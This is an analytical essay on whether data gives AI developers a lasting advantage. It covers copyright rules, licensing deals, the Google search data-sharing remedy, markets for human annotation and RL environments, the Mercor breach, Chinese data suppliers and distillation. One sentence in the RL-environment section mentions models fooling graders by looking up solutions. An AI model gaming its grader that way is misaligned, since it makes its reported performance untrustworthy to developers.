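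The obvious way around strict copyright rules, as the law firm Freshfields describes it, is to train a model in a permissive country and then release it everywhere. This costs little for a developer that rents its chips, because it can choose a data centre in another country without moving its staff. *Getty* shows that this can work. There is little evidence that copyright law has caused developers to relocate. But the largest Western developers are American and already had chips, power and staff at home, so the lack of a visible exodus from Europe shows little about the law's effect.

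The opposing argument is that developers who want access to a large market will follow its rules everywhere, since training a separate model for Europe would cost far more than following Europe's rule worldwide. This is plausible for opt-outs because developers seem to lose little by obeying them, as the small share of text that Apertus gave up suggests. For a developer with worldwide revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine under the AI Act would be $1.5 billion, as much as Anthropic paid in the *Bartz* settlement. Few companies would risk that to keep such a small share of their text. OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers obeyed a complete ban in tests by Kim and colleagues, but those tests took place before the Act's duty applied, so they don't show that the Act made the crawlers comply.

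The threat of losing access to a market is a weaker reason to comply when the rule is expensive or the developer has little business there. If Europe required a licence for every page, some companies might delay or withhold their European products. Suno could obey much of the Munich order by leaving Germany. A developer that gives its model away has no sales to lose. The AI Act's copyright duty covers free models too, but it would be difficult to collect a fine from a company without European assets.

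On 3 November 2026 a judge in São Paulo barred Meta from crawling the websites of news outlets that belong to three Brazilian media associations, or training on their material. Meta had announced business terms, due to take effect on 20 November, that would let it copy material from news organisations' own websites. The associations said Meta was demanding free content in exchange for continued use of its platforms, and the order also bars it from penalising outlets that refuse the terms. The order is provisional, as The Rio Times' *Brazil Court Stops Meta Training AI on News* (2026) stresses, and lasts until a final ruling. El País' *Justicia brasileña impuso medida cautelar a Meta para proteger derechos de autor* reports that a Norwegian court had suspended the same terms six days before the Brazilian order. Meta had already said it would postpone them, and Mediafax's *Justiția din Brazilia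 interzice companiei Meta să folosească articole de presă* quotes its earlier explanation that they concerned product information for advertising and recommendations, not training on journalism.

The Brazilian judge ruled without waiting for Meta's response because the new terms were about to take effect. He also accepted that the harm would be irreversible once a model had trained on the articles. The order did not depend on where a model was trained, since Meta has accounts, users and advertisers in Brazil to protect. But the fine of one million reais a day is capped at 100 million reais (about $18.2 million), which is less than an hour's revenue for a company with annual revenue of $200 billion.

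In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority barred Meta from training AI on Brazilians' public posts. Ronaldo Lemos, of a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, warned in ABC News' *Brazil data regulator bans Meta from mining data to train AI models* that the ban would encourage other companies to disclose less, because Meta was the only big technology company that had clearly announced its plans in advance.

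## Does licensed or privately held data give a lasting advantage?

Private data is much easier to withhold than a public web page, because the holder can simply decline to share it. How much the holder gains depends on how easily others can replace the data and how quickly it goes out of date. Archives of news, books and forum posts often have near substitutes, and their owners mostly want to sell licences. Specialist databases, such as Westlaw with its headnotes, add expert organisation to material that may be public. Records of how people use a product are harder to replace, because a rival needs its own users to collect them. Anyone with the right equipment can in principle collect scientific, industrial, driving or robot data, but it takes a lot of time and money.

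### What licensing deals withhold

*AI Licensing Deal Tracker* (Logue, 2026) lists more than 90 publicly disclosed deals in which content owners license material to AI companies. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) lists 48 deals with news publishers, 16 for music and audio, and 12 for images and video. Such counts miss private agreements. Marty Pesis of Troveo, a data supplier, thinks Anthropic has paid for content privately, though it has never announced a deal.

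Few licensing prices are public. Quartz (2026) reports that Reddit disclosed contracts worth $203 million over terms of two to three years, or roughly $68 million to $102 million a year. News Corp's deal averages about $50 million a year.

Most of these deals are non-exclusive, according to Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*, so the publisher can sell the same material to other AI companies. The Associated Press, for example, has licensed material to both OpenAI and Google. Monda's *Ultimate List of Data Licensing Deals for AI* records that OpenAI licensed the agency's stories going back to 1985, and Digiday reports that Google signed its own deal with the agency in January 2025. Competitors may have to pay for the data, but a non-exclusive licence doesn't stop them from getting it.

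Exclusive licences are rare because their price is high relative to their benefit. If five developers would each pay $50 million for an archive, one that wants it alone has to offer at least $250 million to match what the publisher could earn by selling to all five. The extra $200 million only keeps the text out of four rivals' models. The experiments on withheld text suggest that losing a general news archive would barely affect those models, so few developers would pay that much. An archive with no substitute would be worth more to an exclusive buyer, but it would also be worth more to the other four, which raises the price of an exclusive licence.

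### A finance model and a general one

In 2023 the financial information company Bloomberg tested whether specialised data could produce a better model for finance. It trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. The model beat open models of comparable size on financial tasks. But OpenAI released GPT-4, a general model, in the same month that BloombergGPT was announced. Later that year researchers at Queen's University in Canada and the bank J.P. Morgan compared the two on several tasks. GPT-4 correctly answered about 76 per cent of questions about the figures in company reports, and BloombergGPT about 43 per cent.

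The comparison shows that a large collection of financial text couldn't make up for GPT-4's other advantages, which probably included far more computing power. It is limited evidence about private data, because roughly four fifths of Bloomberg's financial text came from web pages and little more than 1 per cent came from articles by Bloomberg's own journalists. The text may still have been useful, since GPT-4 might have done even better if OpenAI had been able to train on it too.

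### What Google learns from searches

Better evidence on private data comes from the US government's antitrust case against Google, because the government could compel Google's engineers to testify about how they use such data. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in web search. It had done so by paying phone makers and others more than $20 billion a year to make its search engine the default, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*. Mehta's opinion on remedies, *Memorandum Opinion* (Mehta, September 2025), explains in detail what Google gains from its users' behaviour.

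When someone searches, Google records the query, the results it showed, which links the person clicked and how quickly they came back. If a person clicks the third result and stays there, that suggests it was better than the first two. Google uses these records to decide which pages to crawl, how often to revisit them and how to rank them. Better results attract more users, and their searches improve the results further. A smaller search engine has too few users to produce the results it would need to keep them.

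Google's Navboost system is essentially a giant table of past queries and clicks. Google trains it on 13 months of data, an amount that its rival Bing would need over 17 years to collect.

A sixteenfold difference matters a great deal for some queries and hardly at all for others. Suppose that a share p of the people who see a certain result click on it. After n people have seen it, the typical error in the search engine's estimate of p is

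error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

If p is one half, 100 views give an error of 5 percentage points, and 1,600 views reduce it to 1.25. That could change which result the engine puts first. If a rival has already recorded a million views, 16 times as many would reduce the error from 0.05 points to about 0.01, and no user would notice. More data of the same kind brings diminishing returns because the first examples resolve the large uncertainties and later ones mostly confirm what the system has already learned.

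The evidence in the case fits this pattern. Mehta found that smaller search engines struggle most with rare queries, local queries such as "best restaurants near me", and queries about recent events. A 2021 Apple study also found that Google's lead over Bing was particularly large on rare queries. The founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo testified that access to Google's data would probably shorten his company's work on its own index by years.

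However, better methods can replace much of the data. RankEmbed, a newer Google ranking model that processes language better, gives better results than earlier models even though Google trained it on a hundredth as much data. It improved results most for rare queries, where having more data had helped most. A rival with a good language model might therefore need much less data than Google has collected, but it would still need some, and Google trained RankEmbed on its own search logs.

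### Does search data improve a chatbot?

The same records appear to matter much less for language models. Google considered pretraining its Gemini models on click data but decided the benefits didn't justify it. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI said their companies don't use click data for pretraining either. Google does use some "Search data" in post-training, to teach a model to write the summaries that appear above search results, but the Justice Department and its co-plaintiff states didn't establish what that data was or how much it mattered.

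Mehta also found that Google's Gemini chatbot had no distinct advantage over its competitors in factual accuracy. He therefore refused to make Google share the data it uses to train Gemini. His finding rests partly on a lack of evidence from the government, which had the burden of supplying it, and it reflects the products of early 2025. Even so, if the largest collection of search records in the world had given Google's language models a clear lead, the government would have had a strong reason to show it.

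Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, argues that Google's index and user data give it an "unbeatable advantage" in services that combine search with generated answers. A chatbot that looks things up can only be as good as the pages it finds. This argument is compatible with Mehta's finding because Google could benefit from its search data even if its language model were no better than anyone else's. The government's expert made much the same point in court but didn't claim that Google's AI products were superior.

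### What Google has to share

Mehta ordered Google to share some of its data because it had gained part of its lead illegally. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (5 December 2025) sets out the terms, which will last six years.

| Data | What rivals receive | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Web index | A list of the pages in the index, with the times when Google first saw and last crawled each one, and a spam score | Once |
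| User data | The queries, clicks and other behaviour behind Navboost and related systems, and behind RankEmbed | At least twice |
| Search results | Google's results for individual queries, through a live connection | Continuously, under a five-year licence |

Google may charge only the marginal cost of supplying the first two, and it doesn't have to hand over its algorithms or trained models. It must remove or disguise personal information before sharing user data. To qualify, a competitor has to meet security standards, pose no risk to US national security and show each year that it still plans to compete. AI companies can apply too, and in his December 2025 opinion Mehta named OpenAI among the firms that should have no trouble being recertified. Recipients may not sell the data or pass it on without permission.

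Rivals get the index only once because it shows them which sites to crawl and how often, and they can then keep their own index up to date. They get user data repeatedly because ranking models need retraining as people's interests change. One Google document gives the example of "us open", which people search for in June to find golf and in September to find tennis.

Google objected that a competitor could train a language model on the user data to imitate Google's rankings. But Google's own expert said he had examined whether rivals could improve their systems, not whether they could match Google's, and Judge Mehta replied that helping them improve was the purpose of the order. The Knight-Georgetown Institute worries instead that Mehta narrowed the government's proposals so much that sharing may achieve little. Sharma thinks the data could help if it is fresh, but points out that it is only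 a small part of what a competitive search engine needs.

Google has appealed and asked Mehta to suspend the sharing in the meantime. PC Gamer's *People use Google because they want to, not because they're forced to* reports Google's argument that it could never recover the trade secrets it disclosed, even if it later won. In May 2026 Mehta refused for the time being because any sharing was still months away, but he required 45 days' notice before it starts so that Google can ask again. By 30 October he was worried about how long the preparations were taking (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*).

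The government has also appealed and wants stronger measures, including stopping Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The appeals court has scheduled oral arguments for January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026). Meanwhile, Google has kept collecting new data, so the 13 months of data meant to help rivals catch up gets a little more out of date with each month of delay.

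### Why renewal matters

An archive and a continuing supply of data can be equally useful on the day a developer gets them and differ greatly afterwards. Suppose that data loses a share d of its usefulness each year. A developer that loses access to new data still has

(1 − d)ᵗ

of the original value after t years. If d is 5 per cent, as it might be for a collection of old novels or court opinions, 86 per cent remains after three years, and the developer has little reason to come back. If d is 50 per cent, only 12.5 per cent remains, so the owner can renegotiate.

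guywj, in *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint*, makes a similar distinction between stocks and flows of data, and adds that a flow gives its owner no power unless a single institution controls it. Readings from sensors in factories renew themselves constantly, but thousands of firms hold them, and a developer refused by one can approach another. Google's search logs pass both tests, as they renew themselves every second and belong to one company.

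The advantage of holding expensive measurements is often a head start. If a company's test cars have recorded 20 million miles and a rival can record 10 million miles a year, the rival is about two years behind, or less if it has good simulations or needs fewer miles. The lead lasts only as long as the first company keeps collecting useful data faster than the rival. Even then, returns diminish, because another million miles of ordinary motorway driving improves a system little, and the rare cases are the most valuable, as with search queries.

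Data can be very valuable without giving anyone an exclusive advantage. The Protein Data Bank, for example, is an open collection of protein structures that scientists around the world have measured and carefully labelled. Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure. No company could have produced the collection quickly, but any of them could download it, so DeepMind's lead had to come from something other than access to the data. guywj points out that scientists might not have contributed if one country or company had planned to keep the results for itself.

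### National datasets as bargaining power

Some policy advisers hope that countries without leading AI companies can trade their data for access to the best models. A country might offer its health records or satellite images in return for a guarantee that its hospitals and ministries can use a model that the United States might otherwise restrict. guywj objects that such proposals rarely specify which data would give a country power over a developer, or for how long.

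Britain's National Health Service is a frequent example. Its patient records cover a large population and grow every day, and no foreign company can recreate them. But if the government gave a developer a single bulk copy, the developer might learn enough from it to go years without an update. The government can't remove that knowledge from the model after training, so it would get only what it negotiated at the start. Owners of fine-tuning data have a little more influence because developers repeat that stage more often, but a better base model may eventually need less of that data.

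Ukraine has tried to avoid this problem with its millions of combat drone videos. According to guywj, who draws on an article in the legal publication *Lawfare*, Ukraine lets American partners train on the footage but not take copies away, and a centre in its defence ministry can change the terms or end access. Footage from 2023 is already less useful against the electronic jamming of 2025, so partners have to keep returning for newer footage.

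Streaming the videos protects Ukraine against copying, but Ukraine cannot remove what a model has already learned from them. Its bargaining power therefore depends on how quickly the war changes. If the fighting stopped, an old model might stay useful for much longer. Ukraine also needs its partners' technology, which makes any threat to cut them off less credible.

An owner keeps more control if a model retrieves the data to answer questions instead of training on it. With this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, the data stays on the owner's servers and the model receives only the passages relevant to each question. If the owner cuts off access, the model can no longer look up the answers. A health service could let a model retrieve records inside its own systems, and a publisher could let a chatbot quote today's news but refuse permission to train on it.

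Licensing deals increasingly cover live access or attribution. Media and the Machine counted two such deals in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and projects 34 for 2026. Under OpenAI's three-year agreement with the news site Axios, for example, ChatGPT uses Axios articles to answer questions and links to them.

The licence for live search results in the Google case shows how dependent such access can make a company. Mehta wanted the licence to help competitors while they built their own search engines, so the judgment lets them use it for at most 40 per cent of their US queries in the first year, and the limit falls over the following years. Google may restrict copying of the results, and Mehta agreed that rivals shouldn't use them to train language models. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the committee of experts overseeing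 the remedy told him that AI companies could receive results while Google blocked their use for "grounding" (basing a model's answers on them).

Such conditions are hard to enforce once the text has left the owner's servers. A developer can store the passages it receives, and after enough queries it may hold much of the collection. The owner can slow this by limiting queries and auditing the developer, but cannot directly see what the developer trains on. Cutting off access also removes only the information the model had to look up. A model already trained on medical textbooks and journals would lose access to a hospital's patient records but keep its medical knowledge.

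## Can human preference and expert annotation data be restricted?

Data that developers pay people to create looks much easier to withhold than web text, because it is private from the start, fairly few firms produce it, and almost none of it appears online. But the people who made it keep their knowledge, so another developer can soon hire them to produce similar data.

### From choices between answers to behaviour

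Thousands of human choices between two answers to the same prompt can train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The usual way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If answers A and B have the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

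P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If option A scores 2 and option B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 73 per cent. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result. Training lowers −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the person made. Here −log P is 0.31 if she chose A and 1.31 if she chose B, and the unexpected choice shifts the scores more.

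The reward model then scores the language model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts too far from where it started, because otherwise it learns to produce odd answers that the reward model overrates. Nobody has to read the attempts, so a limited number of human judgements can guide a very large amount of training.

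OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, showed how small that number could be. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors. They used about 13,000 prompts with example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and had the contractors rank between four and nine model answers for each of 33,000 other prompts. Each ranking gives between 6 and 36 pairs, so the full set contained about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, so the reward model learned from fairly noisy judgements.

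In 2022, the work of a few dozen people could improve a model's usefulness more than a hundredfold increase in its size. That made the work valuable, but any developer with a modest budget could commission the same.

### What developers buy now

Models now write fluent answers without much help, and they no longer learn much about difficult work from people picking the better of two answers. Developers therefore pay professionals for worked solutions and for rubrics, which list what a good answer must contain so that another model can mark it. They also buy reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can take actions such as running code or clicking buttons. Each task has a prompt and a grader, usually automatic, that scores the result.

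For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business. They give the example of a copy of a Bloomberg financial terminal, where the model has to find the five-year growth rates of a list of companies and the grader compares its figures with the correct ones. Legal work takes more preparation. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a supplier describes having lawyers from leading firms write up a scenario from a real project, then outline all the emails, messages and files the model would have to search.

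Barber and Denain's interviewees said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that the computing used on each task during training costs about $2,400, so buying cheap, badly made tasks wastes more money than it saves. The most common defect is a grader that the model can fool, for instance by looking up the solution instead of working it out.

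Tasks also have to suit the model's level. Many training methods learn by comparing several attempts at one task, and they learn nothing if all the attempts fail or all succeed. If a model succeeds 2 per cent of the time and makes 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73 per cent.

At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance is only about 6 per cent, and most of the computing is wasted. Tasks can also be too easy, and one interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70 per cent of the time. A set of tasks therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, and developers have to keep buying harder ones. This gives suppliers some continuing leverage over their customers, which the owner of an archive lacks.

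### Who sells it, and for how much

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says in *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025) that each leading AI company spends roughly $1 billion a year on annotation. Figures for reinforcement learning (RL) environments alone are less certain. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over a year, but the investment firm Wing VC, in *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, estimated Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions. Computing still costs far more. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026.

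Much of the money goes to a handful of American suppliers. Surge AI had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, according to Dataconomy (2025). Estimates of Scale AI's revenue that year range from $870 million (*Feeding the machine*, a magazine feature) to more than $1.4 billion (SemiAnalysis). The gap shows how little outsiders know about these private companies. Mercor, founded in 2023, has since passed all of these figures. Its chief executive said in November 2026 that it had made $250 million of gross sales in its latest month, a rate of $3 billion a year, from over 100 customers (NDTV, *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*). Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, was approaching $1 billion a year from AI training (Hornstein and Weinberg, *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*).

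Gross sales overstate what these companies keep. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* says contractors receive 60 to 70 per cent of Mercor's billings, which would leave the company $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion of its $3 billion. Mercor pays its contractors more than $4 million a day. Individual pay varies widely with the work, and *Feeding the machine* mentions about $30 an hour.

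The data market has a few big sellers, but none holds a position like TSMC's in chip manufacturing, where a customer that loses access has almost nowhere else to go. Surge and Mercor compete for the same customers, and new firms can grow very fast. Snorkel AI went from about $20 million to $350 million in annualised revenue within a year of starting to sell finished datasets, according to Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*.

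### Meta buys into a supplier

Meta's purchase of 49 per cent of Scale AI in June 2025, for about $14 billion, gave it influence over a supplier that its rivals depended on, and those rivals left. Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to end the relationship, according to a Reuters report cited in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, and by September Scale had lost important contracts with both Google and OpenAI. Customers worried about whether Scale would stay neutral and protect their data. Revenue at Mercor, another data supplier, quadrupled in the months after the deal (Mint's *The AI startup fueling ChatGPT’s expertise is now valued at $10 billion*).

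Meta may not have meant to deprive anyone of data, since it also hired Scale's chief executive to help lead its AI work. Still, Google would have had a strong reason to stay with Scale if it had been unable to find the same service elsewhere. The episode suggests that losing one supplier inconveniences a customer with money for months at most. Customers also feared leaks, because an order for training data reveals which skills a developer is working on, and a supplier that serves several developers sees all their orders.

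A developer can pay to keep a dataset to itself. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Such deals seem more worthwhile than exclusive licences for news archives, because a good set of tasks can improve one specific skill. But exclusivity covers only the finished tasks. It doesn't stop the supplier from asking similar experts to write similar tasks for another developer, or a rival from hiring them directly. More developers are also building environments themselves, partly to keep their priorities secret.

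### The breach at Mercor

Secrecy depends on the supplier's security as well as the developer's. In March 2026 a hacking group planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free program that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. Mercor was among thousands of companies affected. Another group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Mercor confirmed the breach but wouldn't answer questions about Lapsus$'s claims (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

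Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a breach, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Both remained customers. Mercor's own inquiry found "very limited" effects on customers and contractors, but the company had a clear incentive to reach that conclusion. It is still not publicly known whether any finished training data leaked.

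Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, sees the breach as a sign that expert-data firms make the American lead over China vulnerable. The hackers allegedly asked $1 million for a non-exclusive copy, less than the $1.5 million that Mercor was then paying its contractors every day. If the files included a substantial share of the company's projects, a buyer would have got years of expert work for a small fraction of its cost, and nobody could have taken it back.

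The price could equally mean that the files had little value, since a seller with a unique copy of the industry's best data would presumably ask for more. Stolen tasks would also help some developers less than others. A model much weaker than the one the tasks were written for would fail nearly all of them, and a much stronger one would have nothing to learn from them. The tasks would be useful to a close competitor, the kind of developer that most needs excluding, but only until its model became too capable to learn from them.

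### Doing without human labels

A developer who is denied this data can first try to use less of it. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference data or reinforcement learning. Judges found its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 per cent of comparisons. *LIMA* concludes that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it what style to answer in. That conclusion holds up reasonably well for general conversation, but it is a poor guide to the tasks developers now pay for, in which the model has to carry out long pieces of work correctly, whatever its style.

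Language models can also provide preference data. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained one set of models on human preferences and another on a language model's preferences, then asked people to compare both with a model that had received only supervised fine-tuning.

| Test | Trained on human feedback | Trained on model feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the fine-tuned model's | 73% | 71% |
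| Helpful answers preferred to the fine-tuned model's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The differences on the first two tests are too small to matter, and by the paper's estimate, model labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. However, the tasks were easy to judge. A later paper, *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2024), collected human and model labels for the same 10,000 pairs of answers and trained reward models on different mixtures. Reward models trained on the best mixtures scored 7 to 13 per cent better on a standard test than those trained on either kind of label alone. Human judgement added most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns. A developer cut off from human labels would lose something by relying on models, but probably not much on ordinary requests.

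Some tasks need no judge. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason by reinforcement learning without any worked examples. A program checked whether its final answers were right and in the required format. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Anyone with a pretrained model, enough chips and a stock of problems with known answers can do the same, and such problems are plentiful in mathematics and programming.

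Law, medicine and office work offer fewer answers that a program can check, so a person has to decide what counts as good, and human effort has moved from marking answers to designing the test. Alex Ratner, who runs Snorkel, told Reuters that all useful training data will need both human input and automation for the foreseeable future. He has a commercial interest in that claim because he sells both, but the people Barber and Denain interviewed support the part about human input. They named quality control over human task writers as the main obstacle to growth.

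Developers without access to experts can also copy answers from a rival's model, which saves them much of this work.

### Could China build its own industry?

Chinese developers currently buy from the same American firms. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk summarises an August 2026 Forbes report that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. The figure is uncertain because Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs in the business, who relied on estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It averages about $83 million per lab, less than a tenth of the $1 billion that ARI attributes to each leading American company. AfterQuery, a smaller supplier, gets at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers, but Mercor got only about 2 per cent of its second-quarter revenue from them.

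Interconnected, a blog whose writer had visited most of the leading Chinese labs, reported that China had no full-fledged data industry to serve them. One team had tried local suppliers and found the quality poor. The blogger expects this to change because he thinks the business has low margins and few barriers to entry. He thinks local firms will appear if local labs want to pay, and that catching up will be far easier than building advanced lithography machines.

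China already has some suppliers of its own. Kannegieter names Dataocean AI and Datatang, along with branches of SenseTime, Baidu and Tencent, as makers of specialised datasets. Much Chinese annotation, though, does not require specialist expertise. Feng (2025) visited a company whose 60 or so employees in China were labelling street maps for a self-driving system, which takes care but no training in law or medicine. In September 2026 investors valued a company described as China's answer to Surge AI at $1 billion on $30 million of orders (Osawa, in *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*). Those orders come to about 6 per cent of what Chinese labs reportedly spend with American suppliers. The valuation shows that investors expect the market to grow quickly, and a ban on American sales would speed up that growth.

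China could therefore probably build this industry, but it has not done so yet. It has plenty of doctors, engineers and lawyers, but lacks experience in managing thousands of them to produce consistently useful training data. American suppliers gained that experience by working for demanding customers with large budgets. Mercor took 27 months to grow from $1 million to $3 billion in annualised sales, so a Chinese firm with committed customers might need two or three years to become a good substitute, though this is a guess based on one exceptional company. Tasks set in American legal practice or American business software would still be harder to produce in China.

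### Checking who the customer is

American politicians have noticed these sales. In August 2026 Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, said that data companies that want US government contracts should stop helping any firm the Pentagon has designated a Chinese military company (King (2026), in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China found in a joint report that American firms were "helping supply the data that trains PRC models". *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet 观察者网, presents McCaul's demand as an attempt to extend chip restrictions to data and talent.

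McCaul's condition would work best on companies that earn little from China. Mercor could easily give up 2 per cent of its revenue. A supplier that earns $50 million a year from Chinese customers and little from the US government would have no reason to comply. 观察者网, citing Forbes, reports that Surge's contracts with the US Army and Air Force were small. Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal to make every supplier identify its customers would also cover companies with little government income. ARI makes a more modest proposal, that the US export-control agency monitor annotation companies for foreign investment and for American dependence on foreign suppliers.

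Customer checks would catch large, open purchases. Contracts often run to hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars a quarter, and the supplier has to discuss in detail what the customer's model can't yet do, so it is hard to buy the service anonymously. The regulator would also have only dozens of firms to watch. Checks could cover the subject of an order as well as the buyer. The data Tencent reportedly sought included training data for cybersecurity, and a supplier could refuse an order for hacking exercises or virology protocols from any unknown customer, whatever its nationality. That seems more useful than a rule about China for keeping a dangerous skill out of models, though it would do nothing about tasks a developer wrote for itself.

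Buyers could get around such checks in several ways. A Chinese lab could order through a subsidiary or a reseller in another country, and a finished set of tasks is small enough to pass on unnoticed. The lab could also use foreign suppliers such as Appen, an Australian company that Palazzolo describes as increasingly serving Chinese model builders. Or it could recruit experts directly over the internet, including Americans, who might not know who was paying them. Customer checks also don't restrict free collections of environments, which are available to everyone, or prevent theft.

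Even a rule that could be partly evaded would raise costs and cause delay. The delay would be longest in professional work that software cannot grade, and shortest in mathematics and coding. The rule would also cost American suppliers up to $500 million a year in sales, if the Forbes estimate is right, and shift that demand to Chinese competitors that are now too small to meet it.

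## How much capability can be copied from another model's outputs?

Training a new model on a rival model's outputs usually costs much less than paying experts, and it doesn't require the rival's parameters or training data. How much of the rival's ability the new model picks up depends mainly on whether the outputs include the reasoning behind them and on how capable the new model already was.

### Two meanings of distillation

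In the version of distillation that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), one model, the student, learns to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score before it picks one. If sₖ is the score of token k, its probability is

pₖ = e^(sₖ/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose three tokens score 5, 2 and 0. At the normal temperature of 1, their probabilities are 94.6, 4.7 and 0.6 per cent. At a temperature of 3, they are 64, 24 and 12 per cent, so the student can learn more easily from the teacher's second and third choices. Those choices contain information that a single correct answer lacks. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) gives the example of a picture to which the teacher assigns two labels with high probability, which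 suggests that the picture lies near the boundary between them.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean found it best to train on the correct answers as well. The student then minimises

L = α · H(correct answer) + (1 − α) · T² · H(teacher's probabilities),

where each H measures how far the student's predictions are from that target and α sets the balance between the two. Raising the temperature weakens the teacher's influence on training by a factor of about T², and multiplying by T² restores it.

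Most people now use "distillation" to mean training a student model to reproduce text that a teacher model wrote. Only this is possible with closed services such as Claude and ChatGPT. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Olmo 3, points out that they don't give customers the teacher's probabilities, which the original method needs. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, matching probabilities gives the student 200,000 numbers at each position in a text, while the text itself gives it one token. A developer can partly make up for this by collecting more text. Over many answers, tokens appear about as often as the teacher's probabilities imply, so the student learns roughly the same thing, but at greater expense to the developer.

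### Why the reasoning is worth more than the answer

The answer to a problem in the AIME mathematics competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it carries at most about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1000). A student model trained on that answer still has to discover the method. A reasoning trace can be thousands of tokens long, and it shows which approach the teacher model tried, where the approach went wrong and how the model detected the error.

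*MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on Microsoft AI's first reasoning model, found that training on a mixture that included traces ending in wrong answers worked about as well as training only on traces ending in right ones. The student was evidently learning how to work through a problem rather than learning the answers. Sunny Cheung, a Jamestown Foundation analyst who studied more than 60 Chinese military papers on distillation, made a similar point to Reuters, saying that teaching a model the reasoning behind an answer is much harder than teaching it the answer (Defense News' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, 2026).

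Companies therefore have good reason to hide their models' reasoning traces. Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing users the full reasoning of its Gemini models because it feared distillation. He also says that distilled data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning tokens, which outsiders can now get only by working around a service's intended behaviour.

### What students have learned

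Early attempts mostly transferred style. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes GPT-2 and LLaMA models fine-tuned to imitate ChatGPT. The imitation models stayed on task, and human raters often judged their answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of ability, more imitation data brought little improvement and sometimes lowered scores, while larger base models scored steadily higher. These results are still a good reason not to judge an imitation model by how its answers read, but they are a poor guide to what distillation can do now, because the models were weak and learned from ordinary chat answers, not long reasoning traces.

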